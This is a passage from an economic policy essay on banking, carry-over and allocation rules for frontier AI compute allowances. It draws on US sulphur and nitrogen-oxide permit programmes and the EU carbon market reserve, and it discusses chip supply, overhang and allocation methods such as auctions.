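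That estimate is probably too high. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's compute grew faster than OpenAI's, and some of the revenue came from new products and from customers who left competitors. Much of the compute served customers, so part of it was a result of higher sales rather than their cause.

Companies' past spending is also evidence about whether they would save. In early 2025, Amodei estimated in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* that the cost of a model of given quality fell roughly fourfold a year. Companies still spent increasing amounts on training, because smarter models were so valuable. If value were proportional to effective compute and delay did little harm, they should have waited a year and bought four times as much effective compute with the same money. Either returns diminish or delay is very harmful to them, and their behaviour doesn't show which.

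This evidence is also an imperfect guide to how developers would use allowances. A company that spends a billion dollars this year can raise another billion next year, perhaps more easily if its new model is good, but under a fixed allowance it can't get back the FLOPs it uses. I think the evidence points to some saving if unused allowance carries over in full and much less if only half does, though it isn't a safe basis for forecasting what any one company would do.

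### Rivals and research

The loss from waiting, r, could be much higher than an interest rate. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that skipped a year of training could lose its entire lead.

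A developer that saved its allowance might also lose the help that a newer model gives its researchers. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to AI itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's share-offering documents to mean that its core plan is for its AI to improve its successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A developer that believes this would give up a year of training only for a very large gain from saving.

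If every developer saved at once, none would fall behind. But each could then get ahead by spending while the rest waited, so expecting others to save does not by itself make saving attractive.

Efficiency growth also depends partly on the computing that developers would postpone. If experiments draw on the account, a developer that saves everything can't run any and must rely on what others publish. Suppose its efficiency then grows by half instead of tripling. With full carry-over, c × g is 1.5, and saving is worthwhile only if the penalty for waiting is less than 50 percent. A developer that saves a small part of its allowance can drop its least promising experiments and lose little. If the whole industry saves heavily, few new algorithms may appear.

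### Large runs and idle chips

The formulas assume a developer can use compute in any amount, but a frontier model needs one large run. Saving might therefore be worthwhile if a valuable model needs more compute than one year's allowance provides.

Better algorithms make saving less common than it sounds. Suppose a developer has an allowance of 10^27 FLOP a year and its algorithmic efficiency triples annually. Measured in first-year FLOP, its allowance is equivalent to 3 × 10^27 in the second year and 9 × 10^27 in the third. If it wants a model that takes 5 × 10^27, it can train it in the third year without saving, or in the second if it saves its entire first-year allowance, because it then has 6 × 10^27. Saving the first year's allowance would not let it train a model that takes 2 × 10^27 or 8 × 10^27 any sooner.

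While it saves, the developer has to sell an old model. Suppose customers value its best model by the logarithm of the effective compute behind it. If the developer skips the first year's model, it loses ln 3, or about 1.1, that year because customers get the previous year's model instead. In the second year it gains ln 2, or about 0.7, from the double-sized model. By the third year the advantage is gone, because a model trained on one new allowance is better than the double-sized one. Faster efficiency growth therefore makes saving less attractive in this case, the opposite of its effect under the first condition.

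Developers can still earn income from chips they don't need for training, which makes saving their allowance more attractive. Epoch AI reports that xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Many developers would have little choice but to find another use for their chips, because they have already committed to paying for them. Thezvi puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

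Suppose some amount of training is worth $1.00 to a developer, and the chips it needs could earn 40 cents elsewhere. Training now brings a net gain of 60 cents. If the developer instead saves the allowance at a carry-over rate of one-third and efficiency triples, the remaining third does the same work, which is still worth $1.00 under the proportional model. That work needs only a third of the chip time, which costs 13 cents, so the net gain is 87 cents. Saving is therefore better than training immediately if waiting costs less than about 44 percent, whereas under the original condition it was never better at that carry-over rate.

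Chip prices matter more in the logarithmic model. With full carry-over, the saved allowance is again worth $1.00 next year and takes as many FLOP to use as before. If the cost of chip time falls from 40 to 30 cents, the developer nets 70 cents by waiting, compared with 60 cents by training now, and may save. If the cost rises by 30 percent, roughly the increase that Epoch AI reported for 2026, waiting nets only 48 cents and the developer should train now. The developer would therefore have to forecast chip rental prices as well as the progress of its algorithms.

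### What Anthropic's delay would have cost

A company that pauses for safety has already decided to wait, so banking can help even a developer that would never save for profit.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is a useful test. Anthropic wrote that no incident prompted the delay, in a paragraph StanislavKrym reproduces. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company had mentioned the decision a month earlier in the risk section of its share-offering documents, where it gave the length as more than a month. Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January.

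Suppose a developer with a yearly allowance of 10^27 FLOP uses it evenly, then stops for the last six weeks of the calendar year, or about 11.5 percent of the year. Without banking, it forfeits about 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, more than eleven times the European threshold. With full carry-over it keeps all of that, and if only half carries over it keeps about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Without banking, the developer would lose six weeks to the delay and about as much again to the forfeited allowance. If its next model were trained with 11.5 percent fewer FLOP, algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly rate would take almost six weeks to make up the difference. Banking prevents the loss from the forfeited allowance, provided that the developer can find enough chips to catch up.

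The best argument that banking makes caution easier is that a developer can pause training and keep its unused allowance for later. It doesn't have to predict in January that it will want to pause in November, or persuade a regulator that its reason is good enough. A rolling limit would protect a six-week pause equally well, but not a much longer one.

Anthropic's saving would probably have been smaller. Part of the delay may fall in January, when a new yearly allowance would have begun. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time. If the account covered all R&D compute, and pre-training was only a tenth of the compute planned for those weeks, the pause would free 1.2 percent of the yearly allowance instead of 11.5 percent.

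Outsiders can't tell how much computing stopped. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pre-training other models and moved its compute to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Its author still believes Anthropic moved something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. If an allowance covered both kinds of training, a switch to post-training would leave nothing to bank.

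A pause also has other drawbacks that banking would not remove, because saved FLOP do not give a company back lost time. Anthropic warned in investor documents that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to security, safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow.

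Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. But index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise is weak evidence of what a six-week delay costs.

### When the cap is about to fall

The logarithmic model predicts no saving when the allowance is constant. An expected cut changes that, because FLOP will be scarcer next year. If next year's allowance is k times this year's, saving the first FLOP pays when

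c / k > 1 + r

Suppose the regulator announces that it will divide the allowance by three to offset better algorithms. With full carry-over, c / k is 3, and a developer whose cost of waiting is 20 percent saves about 27 percent of its current allowance. If the regulator also divides saved balances by three, c / k is 1 and the developer saves nothing. If developers expect the cap to rise by half, as in the earlier example, c / k is only two-thirds even with full carry-over, so they have more reason to borrow than to save.

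The best-known test of this incentive comes from American power companies. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 created tradable permits, each covering one ton of sulphur dioxide, the gas that causes most acid rain. Companies could bank permits but not borrow them. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered the 263 most polluting generating units. From 2000 the programme covered about 3,200 units, nearly all the fossil-fuel plants in the continental United States, under an annual cap of 8.95 million tons (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*).

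*The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking in the U.S. Acid Rain Program* (Ellerman and Montero, 2005) reports that companies banked 11.65 million permits in the program's five-year first phase, 30 percent of those the government had issued. They cut emissions by about 21 million tons in that time, when the cap required only about 10 million.

Power companies saved permits in the first phase because they knew the second would be much stricter. A plant received permits for 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel it had burned in the late 1980s, and this fell to 1.2 pounds in the second phase. A company could make cheap reductions early and use the spare permits later to avoid expensive ones. Between 2000 and 2002, companies used 3.7 million banked permits, about a third of the total they had saved.

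Nobody predicted the size of the bank well. Early forecasts ranged from two to ten million tons, and one consulting firm later expected 15 million. Companies had misjudged how much they would emit without the programme, and permit prices started much lower than expected. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, compliance was cheaper than forecast partly because railway deregulation had reduced the cost of bringing low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to eastern power plants. An unexpected jump in algorithmic efficiency could similarly leave AI developers with large balances that neither they nor the regulator had planned.

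Many observers thought that the companies had saved too much. Ellerman and Montero had thought so themselves, but they tested the idea by comparing the bank with a model of efficient saving. In the model, companies hold permits for as long as they expect the price to rise at the rate of return they could get on a similarly risky investment. If they expect a faster rise, they buy and hold more, which raises today's price until the extra gain has gone. This is the saving condition for a whole market:

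expected price next year / price this year = 1 + r

The actual bank was reasonably close to the efficient one. It also worked well despite the early forecasting errors, although Ellerman and Montero attribute this to features particular to the programme and warn against assuming the same of other programmes.

Expectations would affect tradable compute permits in a similar way. If developers expected a permit to triple in value by next year, they would bid up the price now, and those with urgent uses would sell fewer. But a power company that cut its emissions early still sold the same electricity, while an AI developer that trains less may have a worse product to sell, so it needs a stronger reason to hold permits.

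The price of sulphur permits also reacted quickly to a proposed rule change. It tripled in 2004 after the government proposed the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which would cut the cap by two-thirds in two steps from 2010. Companies would be able to carry unused permits into the stricter scheme, so existing permits became more valuable before the new limits took effect.

### How saved permits lost their value

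In 2008 a federal appeals court found the stricter scheme, the Clean Air Interstate Rule, unlawful. The Environmental Protection Agency issued a replacement in 2011 that created new permits and did not accept the old ones for compliance. At the government's 2012 auction, the old permits sold for less than a dollar each.

Schmalensee and Stavins sum up the collapse of the permit market with the line "what the government gives, the government can take away", although the government never confiscated anyone's savings. Companies could still use old permits to comply with the original cap, but by 2010 they were emitting only 5.1 million tons a year, far below the 8.95 million the cap allowed. They needed permits for the new limits, and their savings did not count towards those.

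The early reductions were still real. Companies cut emissions sooner than expected because they wanted permits to bank, and each permit that nobody used meant one less ton of pollution. An AI regulator might be tempted to seek a similar result by encouraging developers to save, then replacing the scheme and leaving their balances worthless. This would reduce frontier training overall, but developers would be unlikely to save under the regulator's next scheme.

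They might also stop saving long before that. If a developer thinks there is a probability p that it will lose its whole balance within the year, the saving condition becomes

c × (1 − p) × g > 1 + r

The risk of cancellation works like a lower carry-over rate. With g at 3 and full carry-over, a one-in-three chance of cancellation reduces the left side from 3 to 2, so saving is still worthwhile for many developers under the proportional model. With a carry-over rate of one-half, the same risk reduces it from 1.5 to 1, and saving is no longer worthwhile. In the logarithmic model with a constant allowance, developers have no reason to save even without this risk.

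The sulphur programme suggests that developers who learn of a stricter limit will save more if they expect their balances to survive, as power companies did in 2004, but will spend their balances before the new rules arrive if they expect to lose them. Suppose five developers have each saved one yearly allowance and hear in January that the regulator will cancel all balances in December. If they have the chips, they can use ten yearly allowances that year instead of five, so the regulator's announcement could cause the burst of training that opponents of banking fear.

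The timing of any cancellation is likely to be especially bad with AI, because a regulator has most reason to cancel saved allowances when models start to look dangerous. Developers know this. A developer that expects models to look dangerous in two years has reason to use its saved allowance in the first year, even if it would otherwise have waited for better algorithms or stronger safeguards.

A legal guarantee would reduce developers' fear that the regulator will cancel their saved allowance, but it could leave the regulator unable to act in an emergency. The regulator could instead promise compensation for cancelled allowance. Developers might accept this if the price was fair, though the public would then be paying them not to train. Limiting how much allowance developers can save would reduce how much they could lose in a cancellation.

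Suspending balances would be less drastic than cancelling them, because developers would keep their savings but be unable to use them until the regulator judged it safe. With full carry-over, a developer whose savings were suspended for a year would lose only the return from using them sooner, so it would have less reason to rush to use them before the rule took effect. It would still have some reason to, because a suspension with no end date might turn out to be permanent.

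## How large a run could a saved balance fund?

Even if few developers would save much, a regulator has to plan for one that saves everything. Suppose a developer receives an allowance of A each year, starts with an empty account and saves until year n. The most it can put into a single run that year is

largest run = A × (1 + c + c^2 + … + c^(n−1))

The first term is the current year's allowance, the next is last year's after one reduction, and so on. With full carry-over the sum is n allowances, and it grows for as long as the developer waits. If c is below 1, the sum never exceeds

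A / (1 − c)

because the balance eventually loses as much each year as the developer adds. At a carry-over rate of one-half, for example, a developer with a balance of one allowance receives a second, then loses half of the total and is back where it started. With an allowance of 10^27 FLOP a year, the largest possible runs are (in units of 10^27 FLOP):

| Carry-over rate | In year 2 | In year 3 | In year 5 | Never more than |
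|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.49 | 1.5 |

Mild decay does little to limit a surge. If 90% of the balance carries over each year, the balance is capped at ten annual allowances, but a developer would need 22 years to get within 10% of that cap. In year 5, it could still do a run four times the normal size.

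If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP today will achieve as much as a run of 10^27 FLOP a year from now. Tripling a run's size therefore gives the developer about a year's head start, and doubling it gives seven or eight months.

That assumes developers normally put a whole year's allowance into one run. If the account covers all R&D compute, and a final run normally takes a tenth of it, as Calero estimates, the usual run is 10^26 FLOP. Three years of savings would then be enough for a run thirty times as large, equivalent to about three years of algorithmic progress. The developer probably wouldn't get the full benefit of such a jump. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a blog post from the GPT-4 era, points out that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, though it doesn't estimate how much better.

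### Four ways to limit a surge

Besides making savings decay, a regulator could prevent them from funding a giant run by limiting how much a developer may hold, how much of its savings it may use each year, or how large any single run may be. The table applies each limit to the developer that saves for two years, again in units of 10^27 FLOP. Savings carry over in full except in the first row.

| Limit | Example | Most it can use in year 3 | Largest run in year 3 | Effect on the incentive to save |
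|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Half of savings carry over | 1.75 | 1.75 | Weaker from the first FLOP saved |
| Ceiling on the balance | Savings of at most 1 | 2 | 2 | Unchanged up to the ceiling, none above it |
| Withdrawal limit | At most 0.5 from savings each year | 1.5 | 1.5 | Little change for small savings, weaker for large ones |
| Per-run cap | At most 1 per run | 3 | 1 | No reason to save for a giant run, but other reasons remain |

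Decay has a serious drawback if banking is meant to reduce what developers lose by being cautious. In the earlier example, the developer that stops for six weeks saves 0.115 units. It loses half of that under decay and nothing under the other three limits. Decay makes more sense as an adjustment for better algorithms than as a way to prevent giant runs.

In this example, a ceiling on the balance protects any pause of up to a year. But once a developer's account is full, any further allowance it doesn't use expires, so it has the same reason to rush in December as it would without banking. A withdrawal limit avoids this problem, but a developer with a balance of 2 would need four years to use it all.

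Under the per-run cap, savings are most useful to a developer that wants to catch up on experiments or train several models. This cap also allows the most activity in a single year, so it would not satisfy anyone worried about the pace of research. It works only if it counts the training a model has already had. Otherwise, a developer could train a model up to the cap, call the run finished and start another on the same model.

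Decay, balance ceilings and withdrawal limits have the same loophole as calendar-year allowances, because a run that spans two calendar years can draw on both years' budgets. Under the withdrawal limit in the table, a developer that has saved one allowance could use 1.5 units at the end of the second year and another 1.5 at the start of the third, for a single run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. This is twice what the limit seems to allow. A rolling limit or a per-run cap would prevent it.

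A per-run cap combined with a ceiling on the balance looks like the best of these options. If both were set at one allowance, no run could exceed 10^27 FLOP, no developer could use more than twice that in a calendar year, and a developer that paused for a year would lose none of its allowance.

### A carry-over rate based on harm

None of this settles what the carry-over rate should be. Most economists who favour banking start with one-for-one exchange, so a permit saved this year is worth one permit next year. But Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable Permits for the Control of Environmental Pollution*, found that when firms can move emissions freely between years, in many cases they cause more damage in early years and less in later ones than would be best for society.

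Firms would rather have a profit now than the same profit later, so they use more of their units early. Suppose Ash has 20 units to divide between two years, and in each year the next unit is worth 100 − 4q million dollars, where q is the number already used that year. If Ash discounts the second year's profit at 20 percent, it uses about 11.4 units in the first year and 8.6 in the second. If each unit does $60 million of harm in either year, society would be better off if Ash used ten in each.

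Kling and Rubin propose "modified banking" to counter this, and say that it should be no harder to run than ordinary banking. A two-year illustration shows how a different exchange rate can correct the timing. Let e be the number of units a developer gets next year for each unit it saves now, or has to repay for each unit it borrows. If the next unit does harm h1 this year and h2 next year, and waiting costs r, the developer's choices match the harm when

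e = (1 + r) × h1 / h2

If harm is the same in both years, e is 1.2 in Ash's case. Savings then earn 20 percent interest and borrowers must repay 20 percent extra, so Ash no longer gains by moving units into the first year.

With AI, the harm per FLOP may well rise over time, because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute. If harm per FLOP triples in a year, e falls to 0.4. One-for-one banking is correct only if harm per FLOP grows exactly as fast as the cost of waiting, which would be a coincidence.

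So the formula can justify fairly heavy decay, but that decay would again penalise pauses. A developer that pauses for a year then trains when each FLOP is more dangerous, and at a rate of 0.4 it loses 60 percent of its saved balance. If it used the year to improve its safeguards and halved the harm from each FLOP, the correct rate would be 0.8. A regulator that applied the same rate to everyone would deduct too much from careful developers and too little from those that merely waited.

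### Flow control in the north-eastern United States

A regulator may worry less about any one developer's saved balance than about all developers using theirs at the same time. American air regulators had the same worry in the 1990s. From 1999, several north-eastern states capped the amount of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, that power plants and large industrial boilers could emit in summer. Companies could bank unused permits. Farrell explains in *The First Year of the NOX Budget* that regulators feared companies might build up spare permits over a series of cool summers, when people would use less air conditioning, then use them all in one later summer and cause a spike in pollution.

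The states responded with a rule called progressive flow control. It took effect when the total bank exceeded 10 percent of the region's yearly emissions budget. Each company could then use only part of its savings at full value:

share at full value = 10 percent of the budget / total bank

For the rest, it had to give up two permits for each ton. In an example from EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004), the budget is 300,000 tons and companies have banked 35,000 permits. A company with 1,000 banked permits can then use 86 percent of them, or 860, at full value and the other 140 at half value, which covers 930 tons. The states chose the 10 percent trigger to leave room for extra fossil-fuel power when nuclear plants were out of service.

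The bank grew from 43,585 permits after the 1999 season to 94,163 after 2002, more than 40 percent of a year's budget. The share of banked permits usable at full value fell from 50 percent in 2000 to 27 percent in 2002. Even at 27 percent, the rule left room for a large spike, because the 78,746 permits banked by the start of the 2002 season could still cover about 50,000 tons, nearly a quarter of the budget.

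The spike did not occur, and emissions stayed below the budget in all four seasons, including the summer of 2002, when bad weather raised ozone levels. The Ozone Transport Commission's *NOx Budget Program 1999-2002 Progress Report* (2003) concluded that flow control may help to keep emissions within budget. A year later, EPA found that flow control had made little difference to emissions. Companies were already polluting less than the budget allowed, and they were preparing for a stricter federal programme that would replace the states' scheme in 2003.

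Companies still surrendered 26,505 permits at the two-for-one rate, even though they didn't need to use up the bank. About 90 percent of those permits were going to lose their value when the new programme began. States exchanged most old permits for a share of about 25,000 new ones but excluded some, including those issued in 1999. Companies therefore handed in their 1999 permits at half value and kept newer ones that they could exchange.

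This slightly eases the concern that developers would rush to use their savings before a regulator cancelled them. The power companies changed which permits they used but polluted the same amount. AI developers could do the same only if the regulator cancelled old allowance and let them keep the new, since they would have nothing to swap if it cancelled both.

Under flow control, the value of a developer's savings would also depend on how much its rivals saved. If five developers each received one unit a year, the discount would apply once their total bank exceeded half a unit. If one developer saved a unit and the others saved nothing, that unit would be worth 0.75. If all five saved a unit, each unit would be worth 0.55. Each developer would be best off with a large bank of its own and a small total bank, as Farrell observes of the power companies. A developer couldn't know the discount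 until the others had also decided how much to save.

That discourages developers from all saving at once, which is what a regulator worried about an industry-wide burst would want. It offers much less protection against a single giant run, because a developer never loses more than half of its savings to the discount, however long it waits. A limit on each company's bank or a discount based on the company's own balance, both of which EPA considered and rejected, would protect better against such a run.

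### Europe's Market Stability Reserve

The European Union leaves companies' savings alone and issues fewer new permits when the total surplus gets too large. Since 2019, its carbon market has had a Market Stability Reserve, which works by fixed rules. European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) sets them out:

- If the surplus is above 1,096 million permits, the EU withholds 24 percent of that number from auctions over the next year and puts them in the reserve.
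- If it is between 833 million and 1,096 million, the EU withholds the amount above 833 million.
- If it is below 400 million, the EU releases 100 million from the reserve.

The surplus at the end of 2025 was about 1,023 million permits, so the EU will withhold about 190 million permits between September 2026 and August 2027. It also cancels any permits the reserve holds above a threshold. It has cancelled more than 3 billion permits since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*.

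This approach protects savers better than flow control, because a banked permit still covers a full tonne. But it leaves fewer new permits for everyone who needs them, including companies that saved nothing. If the 24 percent rule applied to the same five AI developers, and one had saved two units while the others had saved none, the regulator would withhold 0.48 units and each developer would receive about 0.9 instead of 1. The saver could still do a run of 2.9 units instead of 3, and its four rivals would bear most of the cut. A developer might therefore save partly to reduce its rivals' allowances.

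Such a reserve therefore does little to prevent a very large run. It is more useful for correcting a cap that turns out to be too loose, because cancelling permits lowers the total permanently.

The EU has also kept revising its rules. The cancellation threshold was originally the previous year's auction volume, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, and became a fixed 400 million permits in 2024. In April 2026, with energy prices high, the Commission proposed to stop cancelling permits. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, warned that this would "neutralise" the reserve and risk another glut, according to Carbon Pulse's *Axing MSR ‘invalidation clause’ risks new oversupply shock in EU carbon market* (2026). In October, negotiators for the member states and Parliament agreed on a threshold of 700 million. Parliament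 approved it on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, according to *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve* from Votemap, an automated vote tracker.

On the European Commission's figures, the reserve should hold about 647 million permits at the start of 2027. The EU would cancel about 247 million of them under the old threshold and none under the new one. Permits that stay in the reserve can return to the market later. An AI regulator that withheld allowance without cancelling it would also build up a balance, and might face pressure to release it.

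### Finding the chips

A developer can use its saved balance only if it has enough chips. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, using 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days takes about 870,000 H100s.

That would have been difficult for most companies at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic 1 million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI would have had to divert half its chips from customers and other research for over three months. Anthropic might have needed nearly all of its chips, and xAI would not have had enough.

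Rented chips could in principle make up the difference. The world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, and the five best-equipped AI developers probably used fewer than half of them. The surge would take about a ninth of the rest. If chip time cost $2 an hour, the whole run would cost about $4 billion, less than the roughly $6 billion that Anthropic was reportedly spending on compute each quarter by mid-2026.

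Much of that remainder is already used to recommend videos, choose advertisements or serve other companies' customers. It is also spread over many sites and several makes of chip, while a large training run needs chips with fast connections between them. Colossus 1, the xAI data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Even with all of them, the run would take more than nine months.

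A shortage of chips limits an industry-wide burst more than a single company's. If five developers each attempted this run in the same 100 days, together they would need over a quarter of the world's operating AI chips, and rental prices would rise sharply. A single developer with good contracts could avoid most of that problem.

The constraint is also weakening quickly. If OpenAI's computing power keeps growing fourfold a year, it will have about 6.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the surge would use only an eighth of them. A regulator that sets a fixed allowance can't count on scarce hardware to limit the use of large balances for long.

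Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research would be a stronger constraint. Under AI Futures Project's example figures, OpenAI could have used only 5 percent of its 2025 chips for capabilities work, so the same run would have taken almost three years. The minimum shares would effectively limit withdrawals from the saved balance, but that limit would loosen as OpenAI bought more chips.

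### When a limit is lifted

This section has so far assumed that the regulator keeps its cap in place. The larger fear about slowing AI is overhang, the sudden progress that might follow when a limit ends. AI Impacts argues that overhang can happen only if the limit either ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and if progress can also return to where it would have been without the limit.

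AI Impacts expects that progress would recover part of the ground lost during a pause, but does not know how much and doubts that history offers a good comparison. Suppose AI capability is at 20 on the scale used earlier and rises by ten points a year. If progress recovered fully after a two-year pause, capability would jump almost at once to 40, the level it would have reached without the pause. If it recovered nothing, capability would start again from 20 and reach 30 a year later, so the pause would have delayed progress by two full years.

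Calero argues against short pauses on the grounds that a quick return would follow, though he does not expect a complete one. He also thinks overhang may grow more slowly in a long slowdown. Chipmakers improve largely through experience and large-scale production, so several years of weaker demand would slow their progress too. A six-month pause would have a negligible effect on it.

The case for a slower return is that AI progress depends on earlier progress. AI Impacts lists several ways a pause would interrupt this: developers would have less revenue to invest, less data from users of new models, more trouble keeping talented staff, and weaker AI tools for their own research. They would also miss the lessons from training runs they didn't do.

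A compute allowance that doesn't limit external inference would preserve some of these advantages. Developers could keep selling their existing models, collecting data and buying chips throughout the slowdown. This would make the limit cheaper for them, but it would probably also create more overhang than a complete halt. AI Futures Project describes unused compute under an international agreement as "dry tinder" that could lead to very fast progress if the agreement dissolved.

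If a government repeals the cap or a court strikes it down, saved allowance no longer matters because nobody needs permission to train. Progress then depends on chips, algorithms and money, and could surge with or without banking. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do about 21 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, seven times as much as the developer in the main example could use after saving for two years.

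If the cap stays, banking adds to the risk because some developers could use three years' allowances at once, with the third year's better algorithms.

Supporters of banking could argue that it offers a gradual way out of the cap. A developer with a balance of 2 units and a withdrawal limit of 0.5 units a year could use 1.5 units a year for four years, and everyone would know the schedule in advance. Developers with large balances might also defend the cap, since repeal would make their savings worthless.

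But they would have to value those savings highly. A developer with enough chips for 21 units a year has far more to gain from repeal than from an extra half unit a year. Calero expects this temptation to grow during a slowdown, as exceeding the limit becomes cheaper and more rewarding. Saved allowance doesn't shrink the stock of chips or slow the improvement in algorithms behind that temptation.

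Raising the cap slowly would relieve some of the pressure without saved balances, and both Calero and AI Impacts favour something like this over a limit that simply ends. Every developer could use the extra allowance, including those that had saved nothing.

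## Who would end up with the allowance?

A regulator that sets a total has to divide it before anyone can save or sell. It could allocate it in proportion to past use, give every developer the same amount, or hold an auction. In the Ash and Elm example, this choice affected only who got the money, because neither company could influence the price. That assumption is doubtful for frontier AI, because there are so few developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten in America. Each method also gives companies a reason to change their behaviour before the allowance is distributed.

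### Allowances based on past use

Dividing the allowance in proportion to past use disrupts companies least. A developer that did a third of the industry's frontier training gets a third of the allowance. But if companies know in advance which year will count, they have a reason to use more compute that year.

Suppose the regulator announces that each developer will receive an annual allowance equal to 80 percent of its 2027 compute use for five years. An extra unit of 10^26 FLOP in 2027 would earn the developer 0.8 units a year, or four units in all. At the chip speed and the price of $2 an hour assumed earlier, the extra unit costs about $140 million to compute. If permits sell for $40 million a unit, the four units are worth $160 million. Ignoring interest, the developer profits even if the computation is useless, so a scheme meant to slow training would increase compute use in 2027.

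If the regulator instead fixes the industry's total, and all developers inflate their use by the same proportion, their shares stay the same and they have wasted the money they spent on the extra compute.

A company that was cautious in the baseline year would get a smaller allowance. If 2026 were the baseline, this would happen to OpenAI because it paused training in September, and to Anthropic because of its delay at the end of the year. The regulator could avoid this by choosing a year before anyone expected the scheme, as the American sulphur programme did by using a baseline from before the 1990 law. But nobody measured AI companies' R&D compute by common rules in earlier years, and a company founded since then would get no allowance.

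### The ratchet effect

The problem gets worse if the regulator keeps adjusting allowances to match recent use. Economists who studied Soviet planning called this the ratchet effect. As Bhaskar explains in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, a factory that met or beat its target got a higher one in later years, so its manager had less reason to try hard. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the manager's choice between a better reward now and an easier target later.

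An AI developer would have the opposite incentive. If using less compute this year means getting a smaller allowance next year, it will use more. Van der Stede (2015), in *Target ratcheting*, describes a similar effect in company budgets, where it adds to the rush to spend money before it expires.

Suppose a developer's new allowance equals its use in the previous year. It has ten units, uses eight and saves two. With full carry-over, it starts the next year with the two it saved and a new allowance of eight. It would have had ten units anyway, so it has gained nothing by saving. More generally, if last year's use has a weight of s in the new allowance, each FLOP saved leaves the developer with this many more FLOP next year:

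c − s

If the regulator averages use over two years, s is one-half, so a developer keeps half the benefit of saving with full carry-over and none at a carry-over rate of one-half.

A developer that uses less compute may lose part of its next allowance to its rivals. If four developers share a fixed total of 40 units in proportion to last year's use, and one used eight units while the others each used ten, the saver gets about 8.4 units and the others get about 10.5 each.

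The ratchet also distorts sales. If Elm sells Ash five of its ten units, Elm's next allowance falls to five and Ash's rises to fifteen. Elm would therefore ask a higher price, and Ash would be willing to pay it because it would also be buying a larger share of future allowances.

If allowances follow recent use, a careful developer that saves compute will get a smaller allowance later, even though the regulator promised to protect its savings. This seems to me a decisive objection to combining banking with such allowances. The regulator could count saved FLOP as used, but then the allocation would no longer follow use and might as well be fixed.

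### Equal shares and split companies

Equal shares avoid both problems, but they reward a company for splitting up. If four developers share 40 units and one of them splits into three, it gets three of the six shares, or 20 units. Each of the others drops from 10 units to about 6.7. Calero notes that company-level caps encourage this kind of evasion, so a regulator would have to prevent splits or count related companies as one.

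The regulator also has to decide who counts as a developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI rules to apply to companies rather than models, with a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development. That trigger works for imposing duties, which companies would rather avoid, but an allowance is worth money. At $40 million a unit, a share of ten units would sell for $400 million a year, so a company just below the trigger might spend enough to cross it and then sell its share.

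Equal shares restrict the leaders most. Calero points out that company-level caps would let followers catch up, which makes some risks worse. Trade would reduce that effect, but it could also increase total training. Suppose Elm has enough chips to use only four of its ten units. Without trade or banking, the other six expire. If Elm can sell them to Ash, the industry does six more units of frontier training under the same cap.

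### Auctions

Nobody gets free allowance at an auction, so companies gain nothing from a high baseline or a split. In a uniform-price auction, where every winner pays the same price per unit, a large bidder may still be able to lower the price of the units it buys by asking for fewer. Montero explains in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (2009) that the price can end up far below the competitive level even with many bidders. A large company might also skip the auction and buy from the winners afterwards.

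Montero solves this by giving each bidder a rebate, so that it pays only what its units would have been worth to the other bidders. In the earlier example, Ash and Elm paid $800 million at auction for 20 units, of which Ash got 15. If Ash hadn't taken part, Elm would have used 15 units instead of 5, and the extra 10 would have been worth $200 million to it. With the rebate, Ash pays that $200 million instead of $600 million. By the same reasoning, Elm pays $150 million instead of $200 million. A company's bid affects how many units it wins but not what it pays for a given number, so it has no reason to understate what the units are worth to it.

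The public receives $350 million instead of $800 million, which is a high price for honest bids. The rebate also doesn't help if a bidder wants units partly to keep them from a competitor, because an honest bid can then exceed what the units are worth for the bidder's own training.

### One developer with three allowances

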